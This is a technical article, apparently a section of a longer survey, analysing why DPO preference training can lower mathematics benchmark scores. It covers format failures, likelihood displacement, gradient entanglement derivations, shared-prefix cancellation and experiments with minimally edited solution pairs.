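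Qwen3-32B's starting score on GSM8K is also oddly low. The model scored 8.6 points higher on MATH-500, even though MATH-500 consists of competition problems and GSM8K of grade-school ones. Some of its GSM8K failures were probably due to how it stated its answers or how the evaluation extracted them. If so, the same problem could easily account for a change of 1.7 points.

By the same calculation, noise in the choice of problems can't explain the larger losses that Meng and colleagues measured. The 18.9-point fall for Llama-3-Instruct is about 10 standard errors, and the falls of 6.4 and 7.7 points for the two Base models are each nearly 4 standard errors.

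These standard errors leave out the randomness of training. Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The average scores of five 8B models on the benchmark suite differed by at most 0.3 points, but those of three 70B models ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Although they measured this only for SFT, not for preference training, it suggests caution about any difference of two or three points between single runs of a large model, including the 405B model's drop on MATH.

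### Have the models forgotten how to do mathematics?

Developers often blame lower math and logic scores on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older skills as training on new material changes its parameters. If they are right, scores should fall more when training changes the parameters more. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct with the SimPO loss at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt.

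| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

At the middle learning rate, the model achieved two thirds of the largest chat gain, and its GSM8K score fell by 1.5 points, which is within the noise. Doubling the learning rate increased the drop to 21.1 points. Meng and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, and the results are consistent with that. But a higher learning rate also changes the model's writing style more, so a style or format problem would produce the same pattern.

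They evaluated the model trained at the highest rate in two ways. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by 13.0 points with five worked examples in the prompt and by 21.1 without them, so a poor fit between the model and one particular prompt can't be the whole explanation. They suggested a mismatch in chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, as one possible cause. This could have worsened the first result, but it would have to affect both evaluations to explain the two losses.

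The same model's MMLU scores are harder to explain by general forgetting. Accuracy fell by about half a point when the evaluation compared the probabilities of the answer options, but by 6.8 points when the model had to write its answer. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but lost some of its ability to write an answer that is marked correct. This could be a loss of reasoning, since these models reason by writing out the steps, or a change in how they present the result.

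Longer answers don't explain the pattern well. After DPO, Llama-3-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 responses were 2% shorter on average, yet it had the largest GSM8K loss of the four DPO models. Mistral-Base's responses became 62% longer, and it lost 6.4 points. Chat response length is only a rough guide to the length of mathematics solutions, though, and a model can skip calculation steps without its chat answers getting shorter.

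### Higher scores with worse formatting

Format problems can noticeably lower scores. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons of 8B and 70B models to models not following the format of the worked examples or repeating themselves. A 2026 study tracks format failures through a DPO stage.

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. Their SFT stage damaged both. The 8B model usually left its reasoning section empty. The 30B model often got stuck reconsidering its reasoning and repeated itself until it reached the 16,384-token limit, sometimes long after finding the right answer.

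They then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own responses, which another model had rated. The average score on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 59.2% for the 8B model and from 61.9% to 64.2% for the 30B model. Most of the 30B model's gain came from MMLU, where it improved by 15.9 points. On the same questions, the share of responses that hit the token limit fell from 33.7% to 7.9%, so the entire improvement could come from finishing more answers rather than from better knowledge or reasoning.

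Meanwhile, the answers became much harder to score. The model was instructed to reply with only the letter of its chosen option. Before SFT, 99% of answers complied, but the share fell to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues trace this to how they selected pairs. They required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one and gave no credit for following the format instruction, so the model learned to write more even when the prompt asked for only a letter.

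On a test of Hong Kong law, the 30B model's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.4% after DPO, or from 75 to 65 correct answers out of 84. The scoring program looked for the option letter at the start of each response, but 29 of the 84 responses began with something else. Only 19 responses were marked wrong, so the program must have accepted at least 10 of those 29. Format failures could explain the entire drop, but someone would have to read the responses to be sure.

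These models had unusual defects before DPO, so the effects won't be the same size in an ordinary chat model. But a preference for longer answers is common in chat data, and the study shows how such a preference can lower a reasoning score without making the model worse at reasoning.

### Telling lost reasoning from lost formatting

The simplest check is to save the model's responses from before and after training, then count how many hit the token limit and how many finished without an answer the scoring program could extract. If accuracy falls by 15 points and the share of responses with no extractable answer rises by 15 points, there is little reason to think the reasoning got worse. Raising the token limit shows how many of the unfinished solutions would have ended correctly.

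A more lenient program or a human reader can rescore the remaining responses. The comparison should cover only problems on which both the original and the trained model gave a complete, readable answer. Otherwise it can mislead, because a model that fails to finish the hardest problems will look more accurate on the rest. A developer can also append to each solution a request for only the final number. If the trained model then gives the right number, its working was probably sound and only the presentation had changed.

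Testing with and without worked examples, and with the model's own chat template, shows whether the drop in scores depends on the prompt. If pass@k, measured by sampling many solutions per problem, holds steady while greedy accuracy falls, the model can still produce correct solutions but does so less often.

These checks can't show which part of the training caused a real loss of reasoning. Identifying that part requires another SFT control, in this case a model trained on only the chosen chat responses with the same number of steps and learning rate. A loss that appears only with DPO would suggest that the cause is the rejected responses and the effects of lowering their probability.

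## How can a correct solution become less likely while the loss improves?

Suppose a model gives the correct solution in a correctness pair a log-probability of −20 and the incorrect one −22. After DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the values are −24 and −40. The correct solution has lost 4 and the incorrect one has lost 18, so the margin has grown from 0 to 14. The loss for the pair is now

$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times14)=-\log 0.802=0.220$$

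The model has become about 55 times less likely to write this correct solution, even though the loss has fallen from its starting value of 0.693.

The loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. That doesn't explain why the chosen response's probability falls, though. Each training step also pushes that probability up, so something must outweigh the upward push.

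### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term likelihood displacement and gave it a formal definition. It occurs when the preference loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ has fallen, but the average log-probability of the chosen responses has fallen too:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

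Displacement can also refer to a single pair whose chosen response has lost probability. A dataset can show displacement on average even if many of its chosen responses have become more likely.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability the chosen response loses must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. In mathematics, a shift to the same derivation in different words would be benign, while a shift to a derivation with a sign error would be catastrophic. The log-probability of the chosen solution is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it which has happened.

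Catastrophic displacement can happen even with one-word responses. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to prefer the answer "No" over "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most probability.

Later measurements on longer responses also show the margin growing while the chosen log-probability falls. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, another small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. The chosen responses lost 11.90 in log-probability and the rejected ones lost 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that trained GPT-2 Medium for 1,000 passes through 100 pairs. Between the first pass and the last, the average chosen log-probability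 fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the rejected one from −258.9 to −436.9. The model became less likely to produce the chosen responses, and the margin grew only because the rejected ones lost even more log-probability.

### What one step does to both responses

Yuan and colleagues trace the fall to an effect they call gradient entanglement: the change in the chosen response's log-probability depends on the rejected response's gradient, and the reverse. The derivation takes only a few lines. Let

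$$g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Each gradient is a list with one number per model parameter, which gives the rate at which the response's log-probability rises as that parameter increases. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)>0$$

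If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in a log-probability. It is the inner product of the response's gradient with the parameter change, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the chosen response, this gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\langle g_w,\,C(g_w-g_l)\rangle=C\left(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right)$$

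and for the rejected response,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\langle g_l,\,C(g_w-g_l)\rangle=C\left(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The squared norm of the chosen gradient, $\|g_w\|^2$, is never negative. It represents the effect on the chosen response of pushing only that response up. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ represents the effect on the chosen response of pushing the rejected one down. It is positive when parameter changes that make one response more likely also tend to make the other more likely.

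Correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problem often have a positive inner product because they use the same quantities and notation and may share most of their steps. A change that makes the incorrect solution less likely therefore also pushes down the probability of the correct one, by an amount that differs from token to token. If this downward push is larger than the upward push from training on the correct solution, the correct solution becomes less likely.

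The margin still can't shrink. Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change gives

$$\Delta m\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-2\langle g_w,g_l\rangle+\|g_l\|^2\right)=C\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2\ge0$$

To first order, then, every step on a pair improves its loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever happens to the two responses separately. There are three possible outcomes, apart from ties:

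| Size of the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\Vert g_w\Vert^2$ but below $\Vert g_l\Vert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\Vert g_l\Vert^2$ but below $\Vert g_w\Vert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The chosen response can't fall while the rejected one rises, because the margin would then shrink.

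### A worked example

Suppose the chosen gradient has squared norm 4, the rejected gradient has squared norm 9, and their inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability changes by $4-5=-1$ and the rejected one by $5-9=-4$. Both responses become less likely, but the margin grows by 3.

A model with two parameters could produce these numbers. Let the chosen gradient be (2, 0) and the rejected gradient be about (2.5, 1.66). The chosen response depends only on the first parameter and becomes more likely when that parameter increases. But the rejected response depends on the first parameter more strongly, so the step decreases that parameter. The parameter change is (−0.5, −1.66), which lowers the chosen response's log-probability by $2\times0.5=1$.

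If the inner product were 3 instead of 5, the chosen response would gain 1 and the rejected one would lose 6. The two responses would still have much in common, but not enough for the downward push on the rejected response to cancel the upward push on the chosen one.

SFT on the chosen response uses only the upward push. With the original numbers, a step of the same size would raise the chosen log-probability by 4 and the rejected one by 5. This would explain why SFT on correct solutions also made incorrect ones more likely in Pang and colleagues' experiment. Because the two responses overlap, it is hard to raise or lower the probability of one without moving the other in the same direction.

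The learning rate and $\beta$ enter these formulas only through $C$, which multiplies both changes, so they affect how far a step moves each response's probability but not whether it rises or falls. If a step lowers the probability of a correct solution, tuning them can shrink the drop but not reverse it.

### Why the chosen response often loses

The condition for a fall is easier to interpret in terms of the cosine similarity $\rho$, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two norms. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The chosen response loses probability when

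$$\rho>\frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}$$

In the example, $\rho=5/6$, or about 0.83, and the ratio of the norms is $2/3$. Similar gradients are therefore most likely to lower the probability of the chosen response when the rejected gradient is larger. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often larger.

One likely reason is length, because a response's gradient sums over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Another is that the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to be larger when the model assigns that token a low probability. As DPO lowers the rejected response's probability, the gradient from that response may therefore grow, which would make the next step more likely to lower the chosen response's probability too.

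DPO also gives the two pushes equal weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extended the analysis to losses that weight the upward push by $d_w$ and the downward push by $d_l$. When the gradients are positively correlated, which they report is typical in fine-tuning, the chosen response holds steady or rises and the rejected one holds steady or falls if

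$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

This range is called the disentanglement band. In the example, it runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is too low, so both responses become less likely. With a ratio of 1.5, the chosen response would gain 1 and the rejected one would lose 1.5. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, and no fixed ratio will suit every pair.

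### From one step to a whole training run

Yuan and colleagues looked for these linked movements in full training runs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass through the data, with $\beta=0.1$ and no SFT beforehand. On evaluation pairs, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together during DPO. Both declined overall, and the rejected one fell further.

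When the same models were trained with other preference losses, the chosen log-probability rose under four losses that explicitly reward it. The formulas would predict this, because such a reward increases $d_w$ without changing $d_l$. The rise makes it unlikely that the summaries themselves caused the fall under DPO.

But these are summarization data, and a post can have many good summaries. The experiments tracked probabilities rather than the quality of the models' summaries, so the displacement could have been harmless. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports similar falls in probability with a Llama model on TL;DR and with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback chat data. A significant share of the chosen responses were already severely displaced after one pass, and the displacement worsened with further training. These results add to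 the evidence that displacement is common, but they have the same limitation as evidence about mathematics.

The one-step formulas also mispredict some training runs. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements, using pairs such as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". The chosen response lost probability even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. They suspect the first-order approximation was too loose. Chen and colleagues use their equations to find the direction of change, not to predict exact trajectories.

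A further complication is that models train on many pairs at once. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single step on a single pair raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one, as intended. With many pairs, the gradients from one pair interfered with related responses in others. Extending the derivation to a batch shows how this can happen. If pair $j$ has gradients $g_w^{(j)}$ and $g_l^{(j)}$ and step weight $C_j$, the chosen response of pair $i$ changes by approximately

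$$\sum_j C_j\,\big\langle g_w^{(i)},\;g_w^{(j)}-g_l^{(j)}\big\rangle$$

A correct solution can therefore lose probability because of wrong solutions in other pairs, even if its own pair would have raised it. This could matter when a dataset contains many pairs for each problem. Xu and colleagues used 16 per problem, drawn from four correct and four incorrect solutions, and each incorrect solution probably had a lot in common with all the correct ones. Displacement can also happen without interference between pairs, since Razin and colleagues produced it by training repeatedly on one prompt.

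### Training a model to prefer shorter reasoning

In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use gradient entanglement to explain a loss of accuracy in mathematics. They wanted reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, to use fewer steps. For one baseline, they applied standard DPO to solutions to about 10,000 MATH problems, following a method from the developers of Kimi 1.5. The chosen response was the shortest correct solution. The rejected response was either a longer incorrect solution or a correct one at least 1.5 times as long, so only some of the pairs were correctness pairs.

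The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Pan and colleagues also trained it with SFT on the same chosen solutions, and with DPO plus an SFT term on those solutions. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard competition problems.

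| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.4 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 54.4 | 90.8 |
| Standard DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 55.8 | 92.8 |

To explain the drop under standard DPO, Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 preference pairs during training. Both responses became less likely in 75.4% of the pairs, and both became more likely in 21.2%. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely in only 3.4%. SimPO, which divides each log-probability by the response's length, did better but still failed to separate the two responses in 85.6% of pairs. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO made the model forget good solutions along with bad ones.

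The counts show that displacement was widespread on reasoning data, which the summarization experiments could not show. But the counts are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because they record whether probabilities rose or fell, not the inner products that are supposed to have caused the changes. Interference between pairs could produce the same counts.

Pan and colleagues also attribute the effect partly to a small edit distance between the two responses, meaning that few token changes would turn one into the other. But the edit distance can't literally be small when the rejected solution is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, because the extra tokens alone make it at least half the chosen solution's length. A simpler explanation may be that longer rejected solutions tend to have larger gradients, which is the condition under which both responses become less likely.

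Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain why the standard DPO model was less accurate than the model trained with the added SFT term. Learning to skip necessary steps might have lowered accuracy, but the more accurate model wrote even shorter correct solutions, averaging 2,373 tokens on MATH-500 compared with 2,777 for the standard DPO model.

The SFT control gives mixed evidence that the rejected responses caused the harm. On MATH-500, SFT on the short solutions lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and DPO lowered it by 2.0, so most of that small drop could have come from the chosen solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 33.4% after SFT but fell to 17.0% after DPO, which suggests that the rejected responses caused the drop. DPO did not harm a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in the same way. Its accuracy fell by 0.8 points on AIME 2024,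 rose by 1.9 on AIME 2025, and did not change on LiveCodeBench.

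## What happens when two solutions differ in only a few tokens?

Many wrong solutions are sound apart from one slip. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to find the first error in MATH solutions written by models based on Qwen2-7B. About 75% of the errors were small slips, such as miscalculating, substituting the wrong number or dropping a term. Miscalculations alone made up about 60% of all the errors.

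Suppose a shop has 7 boxes of 8 pens and sells 12 pens, and the question is how many are left. A correctness pair for this problem could be:

- **Chosen:** 7 × 8 = 56. After selling 12 pens, the shop has 56 − 12 = 44.
- **Rejected:** 7 × 8 = 54. After selling 12 pens, the shop has 54 − 12 = 42.

The gradient of a whole response adds up the effects of all its tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens gain probability and which lose it. Yuan and colleagues worked this out token by token for a simpler kind of pair, in which the two responses are identical except for one token. Correctness pairs rarely fit this description exactly, because their final answers have to differ too, but the same analysis applies to the words the two solutions share between their differences, such as "After selling 12 pens".

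### Before the difference

Both solutions begin with "7 × 8 =". The model has read the same text at each of these tokens, so it gives them the same probabilities in both solutions. Let $a$ be the change in the log-probability of this shared prefix since the start of training, and let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the changes for the rest of the chosen and rejected solutions. The margin is

$$m=(a+r_w)-(a+r_l)=r_w-r_l$$

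When two solutions begin with the same tokens, the log-probability terms for that shared prefix cancel in the standard DPO loss, and so do their gradients. Training on the pair therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the prefix's probability, and it gives the model no information about whether those steps are right.

The probability of the shared prefix can still change indirectly, because training on the later tokens alters parameters that the model also uses to predict the prefix. Yuan and colleagues examined responses that differ only in their last token. The indirect change is the same for both responses, and a long prefix makes it more likely to outweigh the intended effect on the last token. Both responses would then become more likely, or both less likely.

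In a simplified model where training changes only the final layer, the indirect effect on most prefix tokens is tiny. The probability of an earlier token such as "×" changes only to the extent that the model assigned probability to "56" or "54" at that position. But an earlier step that correctly uses the number 54 could lose probability. In a real network, training changes every layer, so the side effects could be broader.

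### At the difference

After the equals sign, the two solutions have the same context but different tokens. Suppose that the model gives "56" a probability of 0.5 and "54" a probability of 0.4, and that each number is a single token. The model calculates these probabilities from scores called logits. If the logits could be adjusted directly, one DPO step would raise the logit of "56" by $C$, the step weight from the one-step formulas, and lower that of "54" by the same amount. To first order, the log-probabilities then change, in units of $C$, by

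$$\Delta\log p_{56}=1-p_{56}+p_{54}=1-0.5+0.4=0.9$$

$$\Delta\log p_{54}=-1-p_{56}+p_{54}=-1-0.5+0.4=-1.1$$

This is the intended effect. The theorem in Yuan and colleagues' main text has the two probabilities in the first formula swapped, which would give a gain of 1.1. The derivation in their appendix has the right signs, and the correct token gains in both versions.

The gain is smaller when the model already assigns the correct answer a high probability. If the probabilities were 0.98 for "56" and 0.01 for "54", the gain would be 0.03.

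### After the difference

The next words are the same in both solutions, but they no longer cancel, because one copy follows "56" and the other follows "54". DPO pushes the probability of the first copy up and that of the second down. Yuan and colleagues treat the logits in the two contexts as a single set of parameters, so both pushes act on the same numbers.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some later position, and that the shared token has probability $p$ after the correct step and $q$ after the wrong one. Their formula for the change in the correct solution then simplifies to

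$$\Delta\log p=-2(1-p)(p-q)$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.7$, the shared token loses 0.04 in the correct solution and 0.12 in the wrong one, so the margin still grows. In the correct solution, it takes 23 such tokens to outweigh the gain of 0.9 where the two solutions differ.

| Part of the pair | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "56" against "54" | +0.9 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
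| Each later shared token | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Total with 23 later tokens | −0.02 | −3.86 | +3.84 |
| Total with 100 later tokens | −3.1 | −13.1 | +10.0 |

The loss is this large only if the model is somewhat unsure of the later tokens. If $p=0.99$ and $q=0.98$, each token loses only 0.0002, so canceling the gain would take about 4,500 tokens. Many tokens in a mathematics solution are probably this predictable, since they copy a number or finish a stock phrase.

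### Are the assumptions realistic?

The shared tokens lose probability in the correct solution only if they were already more likely there than in the wrong one. If we swap the two values, so that $p=0.7$ and $q=0.9$, each token gains 0.12. The theorem assumes that at every later position the shared token is at least as likely after the correct step as after the wrong one, and that no other token in the vocabulary is more likely after the correct step than after the wrong one.

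The first part is plausible when someone has made the wrong solution by changing a number in a correct one. The later text was written to follow the correct step, so it should usually fit that step better. A model might also give "Wait" more probability after the erroneous "54", which would leave less for the original continuation. But ordinary connecting words should be about equally likely in both contexts. And if someone instead made the correct solution by fixing a wrong one, the later text may fit the wrong step better. The second part is too strict to hold for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but the total can be negative without it.

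The single set of logits is a stronger assumption. A real network calculates separate logits for each context, using the same parameters, so only part of a push in one context carries over to the other. If a fraction $\kappa$ carries over, the change for the shared token in the correct solution becomes

$$2(1-p)^2-2\kappa(1-p)(1-q)=0.02-0.06\kappa$$

With $\kappa=1$, the token loses 0.04 in probability, as before. With $\kappa=0$, it gains 0.02 because nothing interferes with the upward push. It loses probability only if more than a third of the downward push carries over from the other context. That seems likely when the two contexts differ by one digit, but confirming it would require measuring $\kappa$ in a real model.

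### What does edit distance have to do with it?

The assumption about later tokens comes from Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal's group had observed chosen responses losing probability in datasets where the two responses had a small edit distance. If only a few tokens differ, the training update has its intended effect on only those few, and many identical tokens may follow them.

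But edit distance doesn't reflect where two solutions differ. If two 200-token solutions differ only in the last token, no shared text follows, and the correct solution gains 0.9 from the direct pushes. If they differ only in the tenth token, the 190 shared tokens after it lose 0.04 each, or 7.6 in total, so the correct solution loses 6.7 overall. The edit distance is 1 in both cases. A large edit distance doesn't prevent such losses either, since both responses became less likely in three quarters of Pan and colleagues' pairs, many of which differed greatly in length.

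### Testing the prediction with GPT-2

Yuan and colleagues designed their GPT-2 sentiment experiment to test this analysis. They wrote the right and wrong labels in four formats, which for a positive statement had these chosen responses:

- **Single token:** "Positive."
- **Short suffix:** "Positive sentiment."
- **Long suffix:** "Positive sentiment based on my judgement."
- **Prefix and suffix:** "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement."

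The chosen response became more likely only in the single-token format. Its probability fell with the short suffix and fell more with the long one, as the theorem predicts. The similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients soon turned negative for single tokens, but was positive for the short suffix and higher for the long one.

In the format with both a prefix and a suffix, the token-level gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in somewhat opposite directions. The gradients for the identical tokens were much more alike, and some were almost the same.

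This is good evidence that adding identical text after a difference can lower the probability of the correct response. It is less clear that the loss arises in the way the theorem describes, since the measured gradients did not predict it in the suffix formats. After SFT, the model was probably almost certain of a fixed phrase like "based on my judgement", and the formula predicts very small losses for such tokens. The effect may build up over many steps, which the one-step calculation would miss. The experiment also tracked the probabilities of short labels, so it can't show whether a model would solve fewer mathematics problems.

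### Does DPO penalize correct early steps?

When the chosen and rejected responses start with the same text, DPO's upward and downward pushes on that text cancel. A common explanation for DPO's weak results in mathematics is that wrong solutions often start correctly, and DPO makes those correct first steps less likely. This explanation does not apply to first steps that are identical in both responses. Lin makes this argument for training at several levels of detail. Some general descriptions of DPO give the same impression, such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which explains that every token gets a gradient that pushes chosen tokens up and rejected tokens down. That is true of each response on its own, but it omits the cancellation on shared text.

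The explanation is therefore wrong for early steps that the two solutions share word for word. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) builds its training pairs from a branching search, so the two responses often begin identically, and it removes the shared prefix from the DPO loss to avoid "adverse effects". This fix is unnecessary for the same reason, since removing those tokens from the standard loss changes neither the margin nor the gradient.

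Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO treats the correct steps before an error as part of the prompt. Standard DPO would give the same margin if both responses included those steps instead, so Step-DPO's benefit must come from other features of its pairs, such as starting both solutions with the same steps and stopping soon after the error.

Solutions sampled separately usually don't start with the same steps word for word. If the model chooses between two tokens at each position, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two samples agree at a given position 82% of the time and share fewer than five tokens on average before the first difference. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, they would share about 50 tokens, which may be only a sentence or two.

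After that point, two solutions can contain the same correct step in different words. In one of Pan and colleagues' pairs, both solutions to an exponential equation rewrite the two sides with the same base. The chosen solution does this after several sentences of informal thinking, and the rejected one does it in its first sentence. The wording differs from the start, so nothing cancels, and DPO directly lowers the probability of a correct step in the rejected solution. How much this weakens the same step in the chosen solution depends on how far the effect carries over through the model's parameters. The common explanation may be right for pairs like this.

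DPO penalizes correct work most clearly in the steps after an error. In the pen example, 54 − 12 = 42 is correct arithmetic applied to a wrong number, and DPO pushes its probability down along with that of the mistake. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) also object in *GAW-PO* to penalizing whole responses, because they may contain valid calculations and useful phrasing.

One proposed method reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of chosen responses. Because a token's gradient depends on its context, the method can treat two uses of the same number differently. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained this way on general preference data scored an average of 0.97 points higher than one trained with standard DPO across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering.

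But the method's weights also change how DPO treats shared prefixes. Every rejected token gets between 27% and 73% of the standard penalty, while chosen tokens keep their full upward push. The two pushes on a shared prefix therefore no longer cancel, and the net push is upward. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger net upward push on the chosen response rather than from picking out the right tokens to penalize.

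### Length-normalized losses

Shared prefixes also fail to cancel in losses that divide each response's log-probability by its length, unless the two responses are equally long. SimPO, which Lin's method builds on, is one such loss. If $A$ is the log-probability of the shared prefix, its contribution to the difference that SimPO tries to increase is

$$\beta A\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

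Suppose the correct solution has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 200. The factor in brackets is +0.005, so training pushes the probability of the shared prefix up, half as strongly as it does for tokens that appear only in the correct solution. If the lengths are swapped, the factor is −0.005 and training pushes the probability of the shared prefix down.

A length-normalized loss can therefore lower the probability of correct early steps that both solutions share, as critics say standard DPO does. This happens when the correct solution is longer, perhaps because it includes a check of the work. The normalized version of DPO in Tülu 3 has the same property, since subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities doesn't change the gradient. Lin's comparisons of later steps avoid the problem by putting the earlier steps in the prompt.

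*Marco-o1 v2* removes the prefix that the two solutions share, which would make a difference here. It would also matter whether the removed tokens still count toward each response's length, because that determines how strongly the loss pushes the remaining tokens.

Length normalization can still help with the response as a whole. Yuan and colleagues point out that when one response is much longer than the other, dividing by length makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise while the rejected one's falls. A developer might therefore see less displacement overall even though some shared opening steps become less likely.

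### Signal dilution

Shared text after an error can cause a second problem, even if the correct solution doesn't lose probability. In the table above, the contrast between "56" and "54" adds 2.0 to the margin. If 100 shared tokens follow, they add another 8.0, so 80% of the improvement comes from text unrelated to the multiplication. The growing margin may lower the loss before the model has learned to multiply 7 by 8, and it shrinks the gradient on every token in the pair, including the wrong number.

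Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this gradient dilution in *TAB-PO*. They study a different task, extracting facts from text into structured records. A correct record and a wrong one may differ in a single label but share all their brackets and field names. They separated the tokens that determined the content from those that only provided structure, and found that a visible part of each update in DPO and its variants went to structure. Under standard DPO, that part can't include brackets or field names before the first difference, because the gradients from the two records cancel there.

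Fodeh and colleagues' results don't show that near-identical pairs necessarily do harm. They trained six models on PV-Miner, a set of clinical messages to label, and reported three scores for each, averaged over three training runs. Compared with the SFT starting models, standard DPO raised 10 of the 18 scores and lowered 8. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a gain of 3.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Their own method, which also pushes up the probability of chosen tokens that are unlikely under the model, raised 17 of the 18 scores.

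### Small edits to mathematics solutions

Training on small edits has improved accuracy in mathematics. *PORT* (2024) describes an experiment that paired correct reasoning steps with wrong ones made by corrupting their digits. After DPO on these pairs, Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K was 7.77% higher, in relative terms, than after SFT. A gain of that size would take a model from 50% to about 54%.

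Xu, Yu and colleagues had models insert errors into their own correct solutions. Each edit changed only around ten tokens in a step, and they discarded pairs whose edit distance was too large. They worried that training on such similar pairs would make the correct solutions less likely, so they added an SFT term that applies only when a correct solution is less likely than under the reference model. The table gives percent accuracy. The full method combines the edited steps with ordinary correctness pairs.

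| Training | Qwen2-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2-7B: MATH | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Full method | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Full method without the SFT term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

Training on only the edited steps improved all four scores. Removing the SFT term from the full method lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so any damage the similar pairs did without it must have been small. However, the table has no run that used only edited steps without the SFT term, which would have tested the edit-distance argument most directly.

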